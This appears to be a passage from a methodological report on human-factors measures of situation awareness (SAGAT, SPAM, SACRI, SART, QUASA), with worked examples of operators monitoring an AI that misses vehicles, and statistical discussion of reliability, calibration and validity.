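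Response time is less helpful for the question that matters most here, which is how many vehicles are on the southern road. The operator glances at the map, sees no flags and says "none" in two seconds. She answers quickly because she is confident, but she is wrong. Only correct answers count toward the timing score, so if the tester reports nothing else, the results won't show her mistake.

She might also take the question as a hint, open the southern video, and count eighteen vehicles in twenty seconds. SPAM would then record a slow but correct answer, although she knew nothing about the southern road before the question. A tester who uses SPAM with an AI that can miss things should report accuracy as well as response time, and log which displays people opened before they answered.

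SPAM can be made more natural than a freeze. Moens and colleagues note that a confederate can ask the questions as part of the scenario. For example, the operator's commander might radio her and ask what is on the southern road.

### SACRI in nuclear control rooms

Control-room operators often need to know which way a measurement is moving more than its exact value, so Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø adapted SAGAT in a paper that also appears in Garland and Endsley's proceedings. Their Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI) covers 35 measurements in a nuclear plant, such as the level in the pressuriser. It has three questions about each one, 105 in all: how it has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will change in the next few minutes. At each freeze, the operators turn away from the displays and answer twelve of the questions. In one scenario, the researchers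 froze the simulator thirteen times.

The marking comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to notice a change from the inclination to report one. Let H be the share of real changes that the operator reports, and F the share of steady measurements that she wrongly says have changed. When H is at least as large as F, the standard formula for her sensitivity is

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

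A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An operator who catches five of six real changes and raises one false alarm over six steady measurements scores 0.90. Another who catches the same five but raises four false alarms scores 0.68. The same approach would suit a test of operators working with AI, because it distinguishes those who know where the AI is failing from those who distrust it everywhere.

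Collier and Follesø's evidence for SACRI was preliminary. In a study of six research staff, SACRI scores largely followed the order of competence the researchers had predicted (a rank correlation of 0.81) and fell after a disturbance began. A licensed crew also outscored unlicensed staff. Moens and colleagues give SACRI a sensitivity of 75 percent, but that figure represents three of only four studies.

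### How often the methods detect a difference

Moens and colleagues report the main results of Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of SAGAT and SPAM. In 85.5 percent of 152 studies, SAGAT detected the difference that theory predicted, regardless of the field or the participants' experience. SPAM did so in 64 percent.

Some of the SAGAT studies departed from the procedure by asking questions only at the end of a trial, using only one or two freezes, or combining all the queries into a single score. Among the 64 studies that froze the scenario, analysed the results by level or by query, and had enough participants, SAGAT detected the expected difference in 94 percent. The rate for the other 88 studies works out to about 80 percent, so the method seems to tolerate some departures from the procedure.

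The rise to 94 percent is weaker support for the protocol than it looks. Any instrument detects more differences with an adequate sample, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with freezes. Analysing the levels separately also gives researchers more chances to find a difference by luck. If two displays were equally good, three independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false difference 14 percent of the time, and twelve separate queries would do so 46 percent of the time. The drone experiment shows why the levels should still be scored separately, but testers should say beforehand at which level they expect a difference.

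The gap between SAGAT and SPAM should also be interpreted cautiously, because the two percentages come from largely different experiments. Researchers who chose SAGAT may have been comparing displays that differed more. Studies that find no effect are also harder to publish, which could inflate both figures. Still, a gap of more than twenty percentage points is a good reason to prefer SAGAT where a simulation can be stopped.

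### Whether the questions disturb the task

The main worry about SAGAT has long been that stopping people in the middle of a mission disrupts it. Endsley tested this on six former fighter pilots, who each flew fifteen simulated missions against four enemy aircraft. In a third of the missions, she told them there would be no stop. In the rest, she told them there might be one, and half of those did stop, once, for two minutes. This let her separate the effect of a stop from the effect of expecting one. The pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions (p = .86). They were shot down slightly more often when they had been told a stop might come and none did, but the difference was not significant (p = .22).

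This is reassuring only about large effects. The study had only six pilots, and the analysis treated differences in their skill as random variation, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

Later evidence also suggests that SPAM is more disruptive than SAGAT. According to Moens and colleagues, performance or workload suffered in six of fifteen studies that used SPAM and in none of the eleven that checked SAGAT for such effects. If the two methods were equally disruptive, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of all six bad results coming from SPAM studies. A plausible reason for the difference is that SAGAT pauses the task while the operator answers, whereas SPAM adds questions to her ongoing work.

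Reviewers do not all agree on how intrusive these methods are. Moens and colleagues found one review that called SAGAT intrusive, and another that cited a construction study in which SPAM disturbed people less than SAGAT did. Eleven studies without harm also do not rule out that the method does harm in as many as one study in four. Endsley's own precaution, running half of the trials without freezes and comparing the two halves, is easy enough to adopt as a rule whenever performance matters to the test.

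Freezes are still impractical in a live mission, where, as Green and colleagues point out, an interruption can be dangerous as well as unrealistic. Endsley suggests that one pilot might answer questions while another flies, but only with extreme caution. She also describes a study that filmed a nuclear control room, then showed the recording to people who had not been there and stopped it to question them. Nobody knew how closely a viewer's awareness resembles that of someone doing the work. The two may be closer for an operator whose job is to watch video than for a pilot, though an operator watching a recording could not send a drone to look.

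### Whether the questions give away the answers

A question about the southern road may lead the operator to check it as soon as the mission resumes. Endsley replies that questions drawn at random from a complete list cover nearly everything an operator would normally attend to, so no single topic stands out. The six pilots said they had not prepared for the questions, and their results showed no sign that they had.

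The reply is convincing when people already know that each topic matters, as fighter pilots do, but less so for an operator who has never considered that the AI might miss a vehicle. She can learn that it is missing some from the question "On which road is the AI missing more vehicles?", which she will probably see in training, before the first scored mission. All participants get the same training, so comparisons between two displays remain fair, but her score may be higher than it would be in ordinary service.

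Careful wording reduces how much a question reveals to the operator. "How many vehicles are on the southern road?" reveals little if "none" is one of the choices and the tester also asks about roads that really are empty. Asking for the position of the leading southern vehicle reveals that at least one vehicle is there. Questions about the AI's misses can wait until the last freeze. The tester can also compare answers at the first freeze with later ones. If awareness of the southern road jumps only after a question about it, the questions are probably responsible.

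### Whether the answers test memory

Operators have to answer from memory while the screens are blank, and critics object that remembering is not the same as being aware. Endsley's findings partly answer this objection. Her meta-analysis found no relation between SAGAT scores and working memory, and her earlier experiments found no memory decay over freezes of five or six minutes. People seem to retain what they are actively using. These results would not apply to a longer delay, such as waiting until the end of the day to give a questionnaire.

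The objection is stronger for details that a competent operator deliberately looks up on the screen instead of memorizing. She may not remember a truck's exact grid reference because she can read it when she needs it, so a wrong answer would be weak evidence of how well she understands the situation. SPAM handles this case better. Within SAGAT, the remedy is to ask for information in the form she uses, such as the section of road rather than the grid reference or, as in SACRI, the trend rather than the number. One review suggests, without offering data, that SPAM may also partly measure memory because some of its questions concern past events.

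### Whether SPAM measures workload

SPAM scores correlate with workload in some studies, as the method's design would suggest. A busy operator takes longer to find an answer even if she knows exactly where it is. She can also postpone the question until she is less busy, so the test mainly samples her awareness in quiet moments, when it is likely to be at its best. If the AI suddenly produces a dozen flags, a tester using SPAM may learn nothing about what she knew while she was dealing with them.

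It helps to record how long the operator waits before accepting a question separately from the response time, because a long wait at least indicates that she was busy. Limiting how long she may postpone a question would make the sampling fairer, but it would also make the questions more disruptive. Neither measure removes the effect of workload on response time. Testers can therefore tell more clearly from SAGAT whether a new display improves awareness or only makes the job easier.

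### How much rests on judgement

SAGAT is scored objectively, but its results depend on which queries are chosen. Moens and colleagues report that its susceptibility to bias varies with whether the queries are relevant, cover a wide range of requirements and come at random times. The best protection is to publish every query with its results, so that readers can leave out any they think irrelevant and see whether the conclusion changes.

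Evidence on reliability is limited. Green and colleagues call both SAGAT and SPAM reliable on the basis of earlier meta-analyses, but Moens and colleagues found no reliability evidence for SPAM in the reviews they covered, and mixed evidence for SAGAT. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha ranged from .373 to .723, and much of that range is below the usual threshold of .70. Low agreement between queries is not necessarily a fault, because a good set of queries should reveal when a person knows every truck on one road and nothing about the other.

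Repeating a test does not settle whether it is reliable, because awareness itself changes. Gary Reid, a US Air Force workload researcher who contributed to Garland and Endsley's proceedings, describes someone whose workload score rose sharply between a Friday and a Monday, after a weekend ill in bed. The instrument may have been inconsistent, or it may have correctly recorded that the task had become harder. Endsley reports high reliability for SAGAT across two sets of trials, but with only four people.

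### Evidence from the method's inventor

Endsley devised SAGAT, wrote the rules for using it, and carried out the meta-analysis that favours it over its main rival. Other researchers ran most of the experiments she reviewed, but she had to decide which differences theory predicted and which studies followed the protocol, and the figures of 85.5 and 94 percent depend on those decisions. A reviewer who doubted the method might have classified some studies differently.

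Green and colleagues cite some independent support from a meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2022), which found that query scores predict performance. But SAGAT and SPAM scores predict it about equally well, so the finding supports asking factual questions more than freezing the simulation. In a more direct test, researchers with no stake in either method would run both on the same task, using two versions of a display known to differ in the information they show. They would have to state in advance which queries should show the difference, and include some missions without questions.

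## How self-rating surveys produce a score

In a self-rating survey, the operator rates her own awareness on a few scales after the mission, and the tester combines the ratings into a score. This method doesn't need a list of requirements, a record of the true situation or a simulator that can be stopped. The score's meaning depends on which ratings the tester combines and how.

### The ten items of SART

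The best-known survey is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed at Farnborough in Britain and published in 1990. In a chapter of Garland and Endsley's proceedings, he explains that he did not start from a theory of situation awareness. He had aircrew consider descriptions of tactical flight situations and name the ways in which they differed (a method called the repertory grid), and this produced ten scales in three groups:

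- Demand (D) covers how unstable, how variable and how complex the situation is.
- Supply (S) covers how alert the operator is, how hard she concentrates, how widely she divides her attention and how much mental capacity she has to spare.
- Understanding (U) covers how much information she has, how good it is and how familiar the situation is.

The operator rates each item from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The tester adds up the ratings in each group and calculates

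SA = U − (D − S)

Demand and understanding can each range from 3 to 21, and supply from 4 to 28. The lowest possible score is therefore 3 − (21 − 4) = −14, and the highest is 21 − (3 − 28) = 46. Someone who circles the middle of every scale scores 16.

Taylor reasons that awareness depends largely on understanding, adjusted for how well the operator's supply of attention matches the demand for it. Her score goes up when she has more attention available than the situation requires, because she can keep her picture of it up to date, and goes down when she has less, because that picture falls out of date.

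Ratings of understanding, however, account for only 18 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest possible scores. Ratings of attention account for the other 42. None of the ten items separately covers predicting what will happen next, which is level 3 of situation awareness.

Taylor also describes a short version with one rating for each group, and a way to score the long version by averaging the ratings in each group instead of summing them. Both produce scores from −5 to 13. A score of 12 is near the top of that range but below the midpoint of the range for summed ratings, so a published score means little unless the researchers say how they calculated it.

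### Two operators compared

Suppose the operator who checks flagged vehicles (A) and her sceptical colleague (B) both fill in the survey after the mission.

| Group | Item | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Instability | 3 | 5 |
| Demand | Variability | 3 | 5 |
| Demand | Complexity | 3 | 6 |
| Supply | Alertness | 5 | 6 |
| Supply | Concentration | 5 | 6 |
| Supply | Division of attention | 4 | 6 |
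| Supply | Spare capacity | 6 | 4 |
| Understanding | Quantity of information | 6 | 5 |
| Understanding | Quality of information | 6 | 4 |
| Understanding | Familiarity | 6 | 5 |

Operator A has U = 18, S = 20 and D = 9, so she scores 18 − (9 − 20) = 29. Operator B has U = 14, S = 22 and D = 16, and scores 14 − (16 − 22) = 20.

Operator B's score is nine points lower. He loses four points because he rated his understanding lower and seven because he found the mission more demanding, and he gains two because he gave it more attention. He found it demanding partly because he was searching the southern road for vehicles that the AI had missed, so looking for what he didn't know lowered his score.

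Now suppose the developers change the AI so that it merges repeated flags into one list but still finds the same twelve vehicles. Operator B finds the list easier to work with and rates each demand item two points lower, which reduces D from 16 to 10. His score rises from 20 to 26, although he knows no more about the vehicles than before. A tester who looked only at the total would conclude that the new AI had improved his awareness by six points.

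The easier list might help him, because he could use the time he saves to watch the southern video. If he found vehicles there, he would answer more queries correctly and would probably rate his information higher. But under the formula, he gets the six points even if he takes a break instead.

Taylor answered the objection that workload does not belong in a measure of awareness. He replied that aircrew themselves had named these factors, and that researchers argue in a circle when they define awareness narrowly and then accept only evidence that fits the definition. That is a reasonable argument for asking about demand, but a weaker one for subtracting it from the same total. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment by Endsley and colleagues, awareness generally fell as workload rose, but the relation differed considerably from person to person, so a formula that subtracts one point of awareness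 for every point of demand can't be right for all of them.

Taylor calls his own formula "highly simplistic" and says it may need revision where demand is so low that people become bored and complacent. This is a serious limitation for testing AI. An operator who has little to do except watch the AI work would rate demand near its minimum, which would raise her SART score when her attention is most likely to wander.

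### A second task in the cockpit

The same arithmetic works in reverse when researchers make a task harder. For *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, Ayala, Kearns and colleagues (2024) recruited twenty-two pilots with fewer than 350 flying hours and analysed data from twenty-one. The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft through a cruise and a landing, three times with no other task and three times while also pressing a button when they heard a high tone and ignoring low ones. They filled in SART after each flight.

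The mean score fell from 21.5 to 18.0 when the pilots had the second task. Rated demand on attention rose from 6.30 to 10.73, and rated supply of attention rose from 17.69 to 19.28. Together, these two changes account for roughly 2.8 of the 3.5 points lost. The other figures imply that rated understanding fell from 10.1 to 9.4, which accounts for only about 0.7 points. That change was not significant (p = .054), but the p-value is too close to the usual threshold to conclude that understanding stayed the same.

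Ayala and colleagues did not ask the pilots factual questions about the flight, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pilots actually knew less. The pilots flew about as well in both conditions. They landed slightly harder with the second task, but the researchers say the difference was too small to feel. The researchers interpret the SART scores as evidence that the combined task was more demanding, and the ratings best support that interpretation.

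A single survey at the end also cannot show changes during the flight. The pilots took 1.08 seconds on average to respond to a high tone while cruising and 1.45 seconds while landing, so they had less attention to spare during landing. SART could not show this difference because each pilot gave one set of ratings for the whole flight.

Ayala and colleagues print the formula without brackets, as understanding minus demand minus supply, which would subtract points for paying attention. With their figures, that version would need an understanding score of about 45 to reach a total of 21.5, but the maximum is 21. They must have calculated the scores with the brackets, but a tester who copied the printed version into a spreadsheet would get meaningless scores.

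### Demand and workload in control rooms

Nuclear engineers often give operators SART together with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a workload questionnaire that asks about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance. If SART's demand items measure workload, people should answer them much as they answer NASA-TLX.

Braarud (2021), in *Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX)*, examined the validity of NASA TLX and SART for cognitively complex work with machines. Green and colleagues cite the study to support a common criticism of SART, that it largely measures mental workload.

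In *Exploring the Psychometrics of Common Post-Scenario Human Factors Questionnaires*, Kovesdi and Joe (2019) of Idaho National Laboratory examined how individual items group together, using data from four studies in which licensed operators worked through scenarios in a simulated control room. They used principal component analysis, which finds sets of items whose ratings rise and fall together and gives each item a loading between −1 and 1 for how closely it follows its set. SART's three demand items fell into the same set as NASA-TLX's ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort, with loadings of 0.72 to 0.80 for the SART items and 0.74 to 0.79 for the NASA-TLX ratings. SART's supply and understanding items fell into a second set.

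This supports part of the criticism. The demand items do seem to measure workload, so a tester who already uses NASA-TLX learns little from them. It is less clear what the supply items measure. Taylor reports that both supply and demand are associated with NASA-TLX, whereas in the control-room data the supply items grouped with the understanding items. That grouping doesn't establish that the supply and understanding items measure awareness. Operators who feel in control of a scenario might rate both their concentration and their information highly, regardless of what they know about the plant.

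A tester can avoid most of the problem by reporting the three groups separately. In the example of the tidier list, the report would show that demand fell six points and that supply and understanding stayed the same, which accurately describes what the operator felt.

### Surveys that ask about the three levels

Other surveys ask people directly how well they perceived, understood and projected. The Crew Awareness Rating Scale (CARS), for example, asks operators how well they understood what their observations meant for their task. It also asks how much effort that took, but scores the two separately, so an easier task doesn't automatically count as better awareness. The Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS) adapts CARS for infantry missions. One item asks, in effect, how well a soldier could predict what was about to happen.

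The Low-Event Task Subjective Situation Awareness technique (LETSSA) is meant for work in which little happens for long periods, such as driving a train. A survey of this kind might ask the driver to rate how well she anticipated what was coming up on the line. Such surveys are worth considering when testing AI, since an operator whose AI does most of the searching may also have long periods with nothing to do.

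These surveys match the definition of situation awareness better than SART does, but they have less evidence behind them. Moens and colleagues found mixed results on whether CARS and MARS agree with factual queries, and only one study, in a train simulator, in which LETSSA agreed with them. Green and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which MARS did not predict mission performance, while SART had a weak but statistically significant relationship with it. Taylor's own figure for SART is much higher. He reports that the combined score accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in performance, a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.63. The meta-analysis is better evidence because it covers many studies by different researchers. Even if SART predicted performance well, that would not show that it measures situation awareness, because workload also affects performance.

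Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003) wanted to know how automated tools would affect air traffic controllers. In *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, a report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, they reviewed nine existing measures and proposed two new ones under the name SASHA (Situation Awareness for SHAPE, after the project that funded the work). One uses queries during the task. The other is a questionnaire based on what controllers had identified as important to their awareness. Controllers report, for instance, whether they felt ahead of the traffic and whether an aircraft ever called them unexpectedly.

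The question about unexpected calls has one advantage over a general rating. A controller cannot report an aircraft she doesn't know about, but she can report afterward that its call surprised her. The question can therefore identify some gaps in awareness that people could not have reported at the time, but only if those gaps led to a surprise before the survey. The operator who checks flagged vehicles would report no surprises if the mission ended at 10:20, but would report being surprised if it ended at 10:40, after the first vehicles from the southern road had reached the bridge.

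SASHA's content is well suited to AI, but its validity is largely untested. Jeannot and colleagues recommend further work to validate both versions. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, describes the questionnaire as easy to administer and usable in simulations and operational trials, but these practical advantages don't show that it is accurate.

### Whether the ratings are consistent

There is little evidence on the reliability of self-rating surveys, although they are easy to give twice. Moens and colleagues found none for SART, the most popular self-rating tool, in the fourteen reviews they covered. The only surveys with positive results were the one for nursing students and a sport survey called the Cognition Self-Assessment Tool, which gave similar results when the same people took it again.

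The closest estimate of SART's internal consistency comes from *Revisiting the Brief Nuclear Usability Measure* (Kovesdi, 2024), which analysed surveys from ten licensed operators at three nuclear plants. The workload items, including SART's demand items, had an alpha of .79, but the awareness items had an alpha of only .48. The awareness items combined SART's supply and understanding items with NASA-TLX's performance rating, so their alpha does not describe SART alone, and ten people are too few for a firm estimate.

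A low alpha isn't necessarily a defect in SART. An operator may be familiar with a situation and still have poor information about it, so she can rate the two items differently and still be using the survey properly. Repeating the survey after two missions of equal difficulty would be a better check of reliability, provided the operator's awareness was about the same in both.

Low reliability matters most when a tester interprets one person's score. Suppose SART's reliability were as low as .48, and scores varied between operators with a standard deviation of 5 points, as they did in the single-task flights. The typical error in one score would then be

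5 × √(1 − 0.48) = 3.6 points

which is slightly more than the whole effect of the second task on the pilots. Averages over twenty people are much steadier, because random errors partly cancel out. A tester could therefore compare two groups with some confidence but shouldn't make much of one operator's rise from 20 to 24.

Some of the error probably comes from the wording. Taylor mentions a critic who complained that SART's scales are not in plain English, and answers that the general wording lets people use it outside aviation. His own later work partly supports the critic. When he developed a related questionnaire about how well displays suit the way people think, participants struggled to understand low and high "depth" of processing, and he had to redefine the scale. Kovesdi noticed that control-room operators became frustrated when they had to complete several surveys with different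 scales, some running in opposite directions. A practice run in which operators explain what they think each item means would catch much of this.

### When a survey is the right tool

Surveys such as SART remain popular because they take a few minutes and cost almost nothing. SART doesn't mention any particular system or mission, so testers can use it unchanged for a pilot, a reactor operator or someone reviewing drone video, whereas they have to write new queries for each job. Researchers still use SART alongside NASA-TLX, as Xiao and colleagues did in 2026.

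Surveys also don't interrupt the mission, because the operator answers them afterward. Testers can therefore use them in a live exercise where a freeze would be dangerous. But the operator has to remember how aware she was, possibly after many hours. Green and colleagues advise keeping the number of surveys low, because missions in operational tests are often long and tiring and people grow careless with their answers.

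Shortening a survey saves time but may make it less informative. Kovesdi and Joe wanted to replace the fifteen questions that operators answered after each scenario. Their Brief Nuclear Usability Measure has two ratings, one for workload and one for awareness. In Garland and Endsley's proceedings, Michael Vidulich reports that surveys with several scales have proved more sensitive than a single rating of awareness. The brief measure makes up for some of this by asking anyone who gives a low rating to tick the reasons, such as the display, the procedures or the training. Operators fill it in separately before they discuss the scenario, and their answers give the interviewer somewhere to start.

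In a test of AI, a survey is probably most useful as a starting point for follow-up questions. If operator B gives the quality of his information a 4, the tester can ask why, and he may explain that he did not trust the AI's coverage of the southern road. A query could show that he did not know how many vehicles were there, but not that he was worried about them. Taylor meant SART to complement measures of performance by recording how operators experience their work.

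## Why self-rated awareness departs from actual awareness

If operators who rate their awareness highly also know more about the situation, testers can replace factual queries with a survey, which is easier to run. Researchers have given the same people both measures and found mostly weak correlations between the scores. That could mean that surveys measure something other than awareness, or only that both scores contain a lot of random error.

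### How closely ratings follow answers

Endsley's meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020), examined how SART and other self-ratings relate to SAGAT and SPAM, the two main query methods, across several fields. Moens and colleagues, who found no other evidence on the validity of self-ratings in the reviews they covered, call the result a strong divergence. Some studies found moderate correlations between SART and queries, but most found no significant correlation. SACRI, the query method for nuclear control rooms, did not correlate with SART either. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2017) also describes correlations that vary from study to study, starting with a 1998 experiment by Endsley and three co-workers.

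A small experiment can easily miss a real correlation. With twenty people, a correlation has to reach about .44 to be significant. If the true correlation were .30, only about one such experiment in four would find a significant correlation, and it would be .44 or higher. Small experiments on a modest but real relationship would therefore produce much the same pattern that Endsley found, with some moderate correlations and a majority of non-significant ones. Her review is good evidence against close agreement between ratings and answers, but poor evidence that they are unrelated.

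A modest relationship between self-rated and actual awareness would also fit research on how people judge themselves in other areas. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis of tasks such as studying and driving, reports a pooled correlation of .32 between how well people thought they did and how well they actually did. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* combines 22 meta-analyses of abilities such as language, sport and medical skill, with correlations ranging from .09 to .63. Neither paper concerns situation awareness, but if the .32 correlation held there, a tester who compared two random operators and assumed the one with the higher self-rating knew more would be right about 60 percent of the time.

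### Whether unreliable measures explain the gap

Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of survey × reliability of queries)

Reliability runs from 0, where a score is all error, to 1, where it has none. The nursing students' self-rating questionnaire had an alpha of .76, and .5 is within the range reported for SAGAT. With those reliabilities, a researcher would see a correlation of only about .62 (√(.76 × .5)) even if people's ratings followed their knowledge perfectly. SART may be less reliable than that questionnaire. If its reliability were .48, the alpha that Kovesdi found for a set of items including some of SART's, the highest expected correlation would be .49.

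A correlation of .31 between self-rated and actual awareness is half the maximum possible with reliabilities of .76 and .5, so a survey with that result should be judged less harshly than if the maximum were 1. But unreliability probably does not explain the whole gap. If the true relationship were perfect and noise reduced the correlation to .62, about 85 percent of experiments with twenty people would still find a significant correlation. If the correlation were .49, about 60 percent would. Endsley found that most studies did not find a significant correlation. A true correlation of about .5, which noise would reduce to .31, fits her result better, because only a quarter of such experiments would detect it.

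The correlations also suggest that SART scores are not mostly noise, which would correlate weakly with everything. Moens and colleagues report studies in which SART correlated with ratings of workload, and others in which self-rated awareness correlated with confidence, though people who choose high numbers on every scale could produce some of this agreement. Random error also largely cancels out in averages, so if a new display raises the average rating of forty operators but doesn't change their average query score, noise is an unlikely explanation.

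Queries may be less reliable than the formula above assumes. Edgar and colleagues gave 35 serving firefighters 42 true-or-false statements about a simulated factory fire. KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for right-or-wrong answers, was −0.01, meaning that firefighters who judged one statement correctly were no more likely to judge the others correctly. If the total score were that unreliable, no survey could correlate with it. But a low KR-20 doesn't prove that the score is unreliable, because knowing about the roof and knowing about the storage may be separate pieces of knowledge. A researcher who wants to test a survey by correlation should first show that the queries rank the same people in roughly the same order on two comparable missions.

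### What raises or lowers a rating

People cannot allow for facts they never noticed when they rate their own awareness, as with Operator A, who checks flagged vehicles. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen report a similar effect in simulated air combat in *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*. Pilots who were poorly aware of the tactical situation performed poorly but had a low workload, because they did not realise that they should be working harder. People work as hard as they think they need to, so poor awareness can make a mission feel easy.

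*Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)* reports that only four of forty nurses had a good score on SAGAT queries, meaning full marks on all four parts of the test, while twenty were very or extremely confident. This strict definition of a good score exaggerates the contrast, since the average nurse got 2.33 of the four. A tester would also need to know whether the confident nurses were the ones who scored badly, which the totals do not show.

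Self-ratings also follow confidence. The most direct evidence comes from QUASA, in which people judge statements about the situation as true or false and rate how sure they are of each answer. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people's SART scores correlated positively with their confidence in QUASA and negatively with their accuracy. Because both measures came from the same answers, the study separates confidence from accuracy better than a comparison of two unrelated tests would. However, this is only one study, and in another, QUASA correlated positively with both SAGAT and a self-rating survey, the Crew Awareness Rating Scale.

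People who succeed may rate their awareness favourably even when they answered queries poorly, and people who fail may underrate themselves. Harris and colleagues note that success in air combat is sometimes luck, and they recommend measuring awareness partly to distinguish competent pilots from lucky ones. If the commander closes the bridge for repairs just before the vehicles arrive and the mission ends well, operator A may partly credit their own awareness. Testers can reduce this effect by collecting the survey before anyone announces the result.

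That precaution works less well with an AI that misses things, because much of the operator's feedback comes during the mission and covers only what the AI found. The AI can therefore miss most of the vehicles while seeming to the operator to make no mistakes.

Memory probably contributes too, though the evidence is thinner. Harris and colleagues point out that pilots' workload ratings after a flight may reflect either the average or the worst moment, and awareness ratings have the same ambiguity. Researchers could test how much memory matters by asking some operators for a quick rating during the mission and others only at the end, then comparing how well each group's ratings agree with their answers to queries.

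Replaying the mission can help people remember. In a method described by Harris and colleagues, an instructor reconstructs the flight from cockpit video and simulator records, pauses at important decisions and asks the pilot what he understood at the time. The instructor then compares each answer with the record and scores it 1 or 0. This measures actual awareness without stopping the flight. However, the replay may also show the pilot something he missed, and he may then believe he knew it all along. To avoid this with operator A, the instructor would have to ask her about the southern road before showing her the video of it.

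### How workload enters the score

SART subtracts rated demand from the operator's score, which can distort the score because more demand does not always mean less awareness. In an unmanned-vehicle experiment, Endsley and colleagues measured workload by self-rating and by a secondary task. SA fell by about 20 percent on average, but participants differed widely. For half of them, SA correlated with only one of the workload measures. For 30 percent it correlated with neither, and for only 20 percent it correlated with both.

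Some of the 30 percent may have had a weak relationship that went undetected, since a correlation within one person depends on how many measurements that person provided. Even so, deducting points for demand is risky, especially with people like the unaware fighter pilots. They would have rated demand as low because they did not know what was happening, which would have raised their SART scores.

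Workload also does not affect SART scores in a consistent direction. When Ayala and colleagues gave pilots a second task, SART scores fell, as expected from the formula. But Moens and colleagues report a positive correlation between SART and NASA-TLX, the workload questionnaire. This may be because people who work harder also report concentrating harder, and SART adds points for concentration. A rise in SART can therefore also mean that operators are trying harder.

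### Measuring the gap with confidence ratings

Survey and query scores usually have different scales, so a tester cannot subtract one from the other. *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (McGuinness, 2004) presents a method that solves this by measuring actual and perceived awareness of the same facts. The paper proposes measuring both because both affect decisions. An operator reads a statement such as "There are vehicles on the southern road", marks it true or false, and rates how confident she is in the answer.

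Her calibration is the match between her confidence and how often she is right. The simplest measure of it is

overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct

Suppose operator A judges twenty statements. Ten are about the northern road, and the other ten are about the southern road and the AI's misses. A positive result means she is overconfident, and a negative one means she is underconfident.

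| Statements about | Number | Right | Proportion correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern road | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Southern road and the AI's misses | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Her overall overconfidence is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. The breakdown is more useful, because she is perfectly calibrated about what the AI shows her and badly overconfident about what it doesn't. On the questions about what it doesn't show, she does worse than a coin toss, which would get about five right, because she falsely believes the road is empty.

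The confidence scale needs careful interpretation. McGuinness used QUASA in a 2003 military experiment in which five nations worked together online on a fictional crisis. Every two hours, participants judged whether five statements were true, without consulting anyone or looking anything up, and rated their confidence from "very low" to "very high". Over two weeks, 45 people each judged at least a hundred statements. Each national team was right about 71 percent of the time and appeared underconfident, by between 0.07 and 0.26.

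That underconfidence may come from the scale. McGuinness told participants to mark "very low" when they were guessing, but a guess at a true-or-false statement is right half the time. "Very low" should therefore count as 0.5, and no team should average less than that, but the least confident team averaged about 0.45. If the scale ran from 0 to 1, rescaling it to run from 0.5 to 1 would raise that team's confidence to about 0.73, close to its accuracy. It would also raise the two best-calibrated teams from about 0.63 to about 0.82, making them overconfident by roughly 0.1.

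Asking for a percentage between 50 and 100 avoids the problem. McGuinness describes a 1997 driving study that used this method, in which older drivers were slightly less accurate than younger ones about their situation and distinctly more overconfident. He also cites evidence that people judge their confidence better when they choose between "high" and "low" than when they pick a point on a continuous scale. A two-way choice can show whether people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but a tester cannot subtract the proportion of correct answers from it. Percentages are therefore better for measuring overconfidence, with some practice beforehand.

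The statements also need testing, because their wording can reveal which are false. For example, a false statement made by adding "not" to a true one is often easy to spot. McGuinness used equal numbers of true and false statements and showed them to people who knew nothing about the scenario. If they could tell from the wording which were false, he rewrote those statements.

### Separating knowledge from readiness to believe

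Somebody who marks every statement true will accept all the true ones, which can look like excellent awareness. One team in the 2003 experiment did this to a lesser degree. It correctly accepted 81 percent of the true statements, while the other teams averaged 68 percent, but it also accepted 45 percent of the false ones. The team was more willing than the others to believe what it read, but no better at telling true statements from false ones.

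Edgar and colleagues' version of the method, QASA, reports these two tendencies separately, along with the operator's average confidence. It measures actual awareness with A′, the same sensitivity score that SACRI uses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures readiness to believe with B″. If H is the share of true statements that people accept, F is the share of false ones they accept, and H is larger than F, then

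B″ = (H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)) / (H(1 − H) + F(1 − F))

A negative B″ means a tendency to accept statements, and a positive B″ means a tendency to reject them. The credulous team had a hit rate (H) of 0.81 and a false alarm rate (F) of 0.45, which gives A′ = 0.77 and B″ = −0.23. For the other four teams, an accuracy of 71 percent and an H of 0.68 imply an F of about 0.26, which gives A′ = 0.80 and B″ = 0.06. The credulous team had the highest hit rate but was, if anything, slightly less able than the others to tell true statements from false ones.

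Distinguishing A′ from B″ is useful for testing AI because problems with each have different remedies. An operator with low A′ needs better information. An operator with an acceptable A′ and a strongly negative B″ may have enough information but believe reports too easily, so showing her more data might not help.

Edgar and colleagues regard twenty statements per scenario as the absolute minimum, because with fewer, a handful of answers can greatly change the result. After the test, they discard statements that experts consider unimportant or disagree about, and they distrust any that far fewer than half of the participants judge correctly. In the factory fire, only about a tenth of the firefighters correctly judged the statement "There was only a small amount of storage", probably because people differ on what counts as small.

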